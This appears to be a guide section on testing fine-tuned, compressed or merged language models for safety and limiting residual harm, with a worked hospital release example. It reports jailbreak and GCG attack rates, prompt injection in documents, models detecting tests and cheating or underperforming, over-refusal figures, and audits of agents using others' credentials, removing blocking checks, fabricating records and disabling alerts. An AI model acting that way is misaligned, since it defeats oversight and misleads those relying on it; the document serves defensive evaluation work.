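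The team compared Phoenix with Mistral Medium 3.1 on capability but not on alignment. The safety results appear beside those of other companies' models, and neither the main text nor the appendices give safety figures for Mistral Medium 3.1. The results therefore can't show whether Phoenix is safer than the original or considerably less safe. This matters more because the team started from the pretrained checkpoint and did the assistant training itself, so Phoenix never directly received the safety training in Mistral's own finished assistant. Running the safety tests on both models would have taken very little compute compared with training on a trillion tokens, and would have shown whether the claim is true.

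## Testing an adapted model and limiting the harm it can still do

An organisation can avoid the gap in HTX's evidence on Phoenix by running the same safety tests on the base model and the adapted one. It also needs limits that don't depend on this comparison, because an adapted model can be as safe as its base model and still not be safe enough to use.

### What to test

| Test set | Contents | Failure it can reveal |
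|---|---|---|
| General harmful requests | A public collection, unchanged | Refusals lost in training |
| Cases from the field | Requests from honest and dishonest users, written with the field's professionals | Dangerous advice and broken professional rules |
| Benign twins | Legitimate requests that closely resemble the harmful ones | Over-refusal |
| Conversations | Requests that escalate over several turns, in every language that users speak | Refusals that hold only at the first question |
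| Open questions from outside the field | Ordinary requests for advice or opinions | Emergent misalignment |
| The whole system | The real login, search, documents and tools, with malicious instructions hidden in some documents | Hijacking, leaks and unauthorised actions |

Both models should get the same prompts and settings. If the adaptation started from a bare pretrained model, the comparison should also include the developer's finished assistant, which the organisation could have used instead.

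Testing over several turns matters because a model's refusal often weakens under pressure. In the Japanese medical test by Liu and colleagues, most of the drop in the median safety score occurred by the second turn. The medical models' weaknesses persisted in English, so they were not specific to Japanese. The test did not cover conversations of five to seven turns. A hospital can check its logs for how long real conversations last and test up to that length. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic warned in November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

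Nakao and Takemoto had a language model rewrite each of their 270 harmful robot instructions as a harmless one with nearly the same structure and length. The 72 models they tested refused 11.9 per cent of these harmless instructions on average. They then tried a common quick fix on the 17 least safe models, adding sentences that reminded the model to be responsible. This lowered the average violation rate only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. It also raised the share of harmless instructions that one of the 17, Google's medgemma-4b-it, refused from 7.0 to 96.3 per cent. With the reminder, all 17 models still had violation rates of at least 71.9 per cent, so medgemma-4b-it also failed on most of the harmful instructions.

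### Why general refusal tests say little about a clinic or a court

Most requests in a general refusal test are obviously wrong, but dangerous requests in a hospital often look like normal work. Nakao and Takemoto found that models were generally better at refusing to steal supplies or damage the building than at refusing to delay an emergency response or change a device's settings. The medical version of Llama-2 passed a general test but often failed a medical one.

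Many serious failures don't involve a harmful request. A model that assists a judge could refuse every criminal request and still cite a repealed statute or apply another country's limitation period. A refusal test can't detect these errors because the model should answer the judge's question. Testers need cases with known correct answers, and they need lawyers or clinicians to say how serious each error would be.

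### How many cases a test needs

Microsoft's test of MAI-DS-R1, with 67 failures in 320 queries, gives a fairly imprecise estimate. If p is the observed failure rate in n tests, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the true rate is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is 20.9 per cent and the margin is 4.5 points, so the true rate is plausibly between about 16 and 25 per cent. Halving the margin would take four times as many queries.

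This formula doesn't work if the model never fails, because the margin becomes zero. The upper bound then comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

A hundred tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, as calculated earlier, or about 4,750 tests if one fails.

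The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a hospital writes 100 scenarios and has a language model reword each one 30 times. If the correlation between the results for rewordings of the same scenario is 0.5, the 3,000 tests carry about as much information as:

3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 194 independent tests

With no failures, the upper bound is then about 1.5 per cent instead of 0.1.

Repeating an identical request can reveal faults that appear only sometimes. If a model fails on a request in 10 per cent of attempts, a single attempt misses the fault 90 per cent of the time, five attempts miss it 59 per cent of the time, and 30 miss it 4 per cent of the time. The hospital should therefore spend most of its budget on new cases and repeat only those where a failure could kill someone, about 30 times each. It only has to test the weights it will deploy, but anyone claiming that a training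 method is safe also needs to test several training runs, because the random seed alone can change the result by many points.

Comparing the two models on identical requests makes the test much more precise. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B and to a compressed copy. The two differed on 67 prompts. The original alone complied with 54 of these, and the copy alone complied with 13, so the copy complied less often by:

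(54 − 13) / 400 = 10.3 percentage points

If compression had no effect, each of the 67 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million trials (McNemar's test). The margin of error on the difference is about 3.9 points. Testing each version on its own set of 400 prompts would have given a margin of about 6.7 points, and matching the paired test would require about 1,200 prompts in each set.

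A test that finds no statistically significant difference between two models doesn't prove that they are equally safe, since it may have been too small to detect one. Kaya therefore accepts two versions as equivalent only if the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. Changed answers to individual prompts also prove little. In another of Kaya's tests, even mild compression, to 8 bits per weight, changed the verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts without clearly changing the overall rate.

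The scoring can introduce more error than the sampling. In the same test, an automatic judge rated 21.1 per cent of one model's replies as harmful, compared with an estimated 38.3 per cent from human labels. Many of the disagreements were over replies cut off by the 128-token limit. Kaya did all the human labelling, so the human labels aren't a perfect standard. A hospital could have two clinicians independently label every case on which the two models differ, plus a random sample of the rest.

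### Attackers who adapt

These intervals describe how often the model fails on requests like the tested ones. An attacker looks for requests that make the model fail, so even 3,000 tests without a failure give no upper bound on an attacker's success or on the chance that the model contains a backdoor.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, show that testing a model on a fixed set of harmful requests can understate its vulnerability to attack. They added mathematical skills to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by merging, which combines the weight changes from separately fine-tuned models. On fixed harmful requests, both merged models had an attack success rate of at most 10 per cent. GCG, an automated attack that repeatedly adjusts a prompt to try to make it work, succeeded on 40 per cent of requests with Qwen and 12 per cent with Llama. When the researchers tried six public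 jailbreak templates and counted a success if any of them worked, the rates were 66 to 76 per cent for Qwen and 22 to 24 per cent for Llama.

Most of the weakness was already in Qwen before the merge, since GCG also doubled the success rate on the original model, from 24 to 48 per cent. An organisation can therefore learn a lot by attacking candidate base models before it chooses one. It should report the effort along with the result, because testers with better tools or more time might still find a weakness. For example, it could report that two specialists spent five days with these tools and found no way to reach another patient's record.

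### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of whether six models respect warnings while they work. The researchers compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones.

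These models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use, whereas the usual concern is that models behave better when they notice a test. Their success seemed to depend most on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in 22.8 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers could only roughly match test cases to real ones.

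*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found the opposite effect in a small experiment. Telling Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut the share of runs in which it cheated from 34 to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, but together the two results suggest that adding a fixed allowance to the score can't correct for test awareness.

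Open-weight models also recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) traced the Olmo models through their published checkpoints and found that the awareness was already present after pretraining and grew during supervised fine-tuning. That fine-tuning was part of the developer's general training, so it is unclear whether a hospital's much smaller run would have the same effect. Benchmark results can overstate how safely a model will act outside the test, according to *Evaluation Awareness Is Not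 One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models.

According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that a model could deliberately underperform.

The best precaution is to make the test resemble the model's actual work. OpenAI found that inconsistent answers from simulated tools can reveal to a model that it is being tested, even when the conversation is real. A hospital can test with redacted real questions, the normal interface and patient records whose dates and results agree. It can then run a silent trial, in which the assistant answers real questions for a month but only the reviewers see the answers. OpenAI likewise combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for failures. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила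 слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the agents' search doesn't show how often the failures occur in practice.

### Changes that require a new test

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Compression, or a different program to run the model | Everything, comparing the exact new file with the approved version |
| Merging, or loading two adapters together | Everything, including each skill that the merge should preserve |
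| A new or retrained adapter | Everything |
| A new version of the base model | The file's origin, then everything on both the new base and the new adapted model |
| A new prompt, guard model or tool | The whole system, cases from the field and benign twins |
| New reference documents | Cases on the subjects they cover |

A LoRA file trained on one base model needs new tests when it is applied to another, even if it loads without an error. The correction BA was fitted to the original weights W, and nobody has tested its effect on the new model's weights.

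**Compression.** Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested compressed copies of six models in various formats. AWQ and GPTQ are two ways of storing each weight in about 4 bits. In seven of the 11 copies made with them, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Some examples:

| Model | Format | Change in text quality | Change in refusals |
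|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 points | −68.2 points |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 points | −55.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 points | −22.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 points | −12.3 points |

The 8-bit copies showed no such hidden loss. Kadadekar's largest models had about 7 billion parameters, so the losses may be larger or smaller in bigger models.

Kaya's results show that compression can also have the opposite effect. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused more jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. A copy of Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer once the test had forced the answer's opening words. When Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random ones of the same size, the average effect was close to zero, so the specific pattern of errors seems to matter. Copies of both models in another common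 format, Q4_K_M, showed no shift. A hospital therefore can't use the number of bits to judge whether its copy is safe.

The effect of merging a skill into a model also depends on the base model. Ma and colleagues found that adding the harmless maths skill raised the attack success rate for Mistral-7B, which was already 48 per cent. The rates for Qwen and Llama fell slightly, though mostly because of how the test scored copyright requests.

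Merging two safety-trained models can destroy a skill that one of them had learned. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to grade how harmful medical requests are and another to refuse jailbreaks. They merged the two in four ways. The merged models still refused 81 to 85 per cent of jailbreaks, but grading accuracy fell from 77.0 per cent to at most 12.9 per cent. The refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the grading training had, which is probably why the grading skill was lost. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this loss. The study used only one small model, so it can't establish how often such losses occur.

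### A guard model for finance

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs or outputs. It can catch some failures that remain after testing, but a general guard may not cover a field's rules. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model built for Chinese financial regulation.

The researchers used a language model to extract prohibited behaviour from 3,120 regulatory documents, and experts organised it into 35 categories. Other models then wrote and labelled training examples. Each forbidden request, such as how to fabricate accounts, had a permitted counterpart, such as how to identify fabricated accounts. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on these examples, then trained it further to classify new requests of medium difficulty that it had written itself. Three financial experts labelled the 1,020 test cases.

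The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of violations caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Financial queries | Financial responses | General queries | General responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 16.7 | 22.9 | 79.2 | 79.6 |
| FinGuard | 90.2 | 85.4 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
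| LlamaGuard3-8B | 23.9 | 28.9 | 75.6 | 71.7 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 17.0 | 29.2 | 71.7 | 79.1 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 52.5 | 46.1 | 86.1 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 35.5 | 73.5 | 86.8 | 85.9 |

The gain on financial violations is large, and the training did not reduce general safety performance. Dou and colleagues write that the general guards score higher on general safety, but of those in the table, only Qwen3Guard beats FinGuard on both queries and responses. A bank that wants good coverage of both kinds of harm could run the two together, but it would have to handle false alarms from both.

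FinGuard may do less well on rules it wasn't trained on. The researchers tested it on 100 forbidden requests based on ten other policy documents, and it scored 68.4. False alarms were impossible because every request was a violation, so the score means that it caught 52 of them. After training on those documents, it scored 93.6, which means that it caught 88. The researchers did not measure how many legitimate requests it would have blocked, and they did not test it against general jailbreaks. FinGuard also covers only Chinese rules as they stood when the researchers collected them.

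### When the guard and the model fail together

A guard helps most when it makes different mistakes from the main model. The chance that a harmful answer reaches the user is:

P(harm) = P(model fails) × P(guard misses it, given that the model failed)

If the model fails on 4 per cent of requests and the guard misses 10 per cent of those failures, failures get through on 0.4 per cent of requests. If the wording that misleads the model also misleads the guard, the guard might miss 60 per cent of the failures, and the figure would rise to 2.4 per cent. The guard's average score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so testers should measure how often it misses the main model's actual failures.

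Shared origins make such joint failures more likely. Qwen models labelled FinGuard's training responses, so FinGuard could have inherited some of their blind spots. Dou and colleagues describe a request to relax a bank's risk checks, in which the user insists that nobody wants to bypass compliance. FinGuard caught it, but Qwen3-8B, a much larger Qwen model, and Qwen3Guard all rated it safe. The researchers chose the example to show FinGuard's strength, but it also shows that related models can make the same mistake.

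A guard can also lack the same information as the model. If the input to both omits that a child's weight was recorded 14 months ago, the guard has no basis for blocking a wrong dose. Instructions hidden in a document can target both systems if both process it. The software should withhold the answer if the guard crashes, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the guard by overloading it.

### Controls outside the models

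| Control | What it can stop | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Harmful requests and answers that it recognises | Disguised requests and plausible errors |
| Limited permissions | Access to records or functions that the task doesn't need | Bad advice, and misuse of permitted records |
| Isolation from outside networks | Sending data to an outsider or fetching malicious material | Harm within the organisation's own network |
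| Logging | Repeated failures, once someone reads the logs | The harm done before then |
| Human approval | Errors that the reviewer notices before anyone acts | Errors that look correct to a busy reviewer |
| Rollback | Further harm from a faulty update | Past harm, and faults in the earlier version too |

Permissions and isolation are the strongest of these controls because they don't depend on recognising harmful text, but the model must not be able to change them. According to Infobae, OpenAI's audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. In another case, an agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering the alerts too. The surrounding software should therefore hold the credentials and write the logs to a server that the model can't reach.

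Human approval works only if the reviewer can check the answer quickly. A suggested dose should appear with the patient's weight, the date of the measurement and the relevant passage of the guideline. The hospital can test reviewers by placing 50 wrong drafts among correct ones in a training exercise. If the reviewers approve ten of the wrong drafts, they catch about 80 per cent of such errors.

To be able to roll back, the hospital needs to keep the old weights, adapter, prompt, guard and documents together, because it tested them as a combination. Controls outside the model are quicker to change than the model itself. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend filters, access restrictions and rate limits partly because retraining may lag behind new threats.

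### A release decision for a clinical assistant

Suppose a hospital has adapted a model to draft answers to clinicians' questions from its treatment guidelines. The assistant can read the patient record that is open but can't change it, and it has no internet access. The hospital sets its limits before testing and tests the compressed model file that it will run. The results below are invented, with upper bounds given at 95 per cent confidence.

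| Requirement | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance rises by less than 5 points from the base model | 24 failures in 400 for the base and 28 for the adapted model, a rise of 1 point (90% interval −1 to +3) | Yes |
| Fewer than 3% of harmful requests produce a harmful answer with the guard running | 4 in 400, upper bound 2.3% | Yes |
| Serious errors in fewer than 1% of ordinary questions about adults | 0 in 500, upper bound 0.6% | Yes |
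| A dose for a child without a usable weight in fewer than 1% of such requests | 3 in 600, upper bound 1.3% | No |
| Needless refusals of fewer than 5% of legitimate requests | 7 in 300, upper bound 4.3% | Yes |
| No access to another patient's record | None in five days of attacks by two outside specialists | Yes |

The test found a failure rate of 0.5 per cent for children's doses, but it doesn't show that the true rate is below 1 per cent. The hospital shouldn't relax the limit after seeing the result. It releases the assistant for adult care only, and the software blocks the assistant from opening alongside the record of anyone under 18. A nurse could still type a question about a child without opening the child's record, so the hospital keeps the trained rule and tells staff about the restriction.

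The hospital also records the remaining risk in terms that clinicians can judge. If they ask 2,000 ordinary questions a month, an error rate of 0.6 per cent would mean 12 seriously wrong drafts for them to catch. A determined member of staff could still get harmful text from the model, and a hidden backdoor remains possible. The medical director accepts these risks in writing and is responsible for the decision, because the project's manager has too much interest in releasing the model. The duty pharmacist can switch the assistant off at any hour without asking anyone. The hospital's lawyers check separately whether medical device or AI law requires more.

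After release, clinicians review a random sample of 200 answers a week. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.5 per cent, they should find one a week on average. At that rate, they would find five or more in a week only about once in five years, so the hospital withdraws the assistant if they do. If the rate rose to 3 per cent, they would find five or more in about 70 per cent of weeks. The hospital also withdraws the assistant immediately if a wrong answer contributes to a patient's injury, if another patient's data appears, if the logs stop or if the hash of the weights changes unexpectedly.

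When the hospital withdraws the assistant, staff go back to searching the guidelines themselves. The hospital restores an earlier version only after testing it for the same fault.
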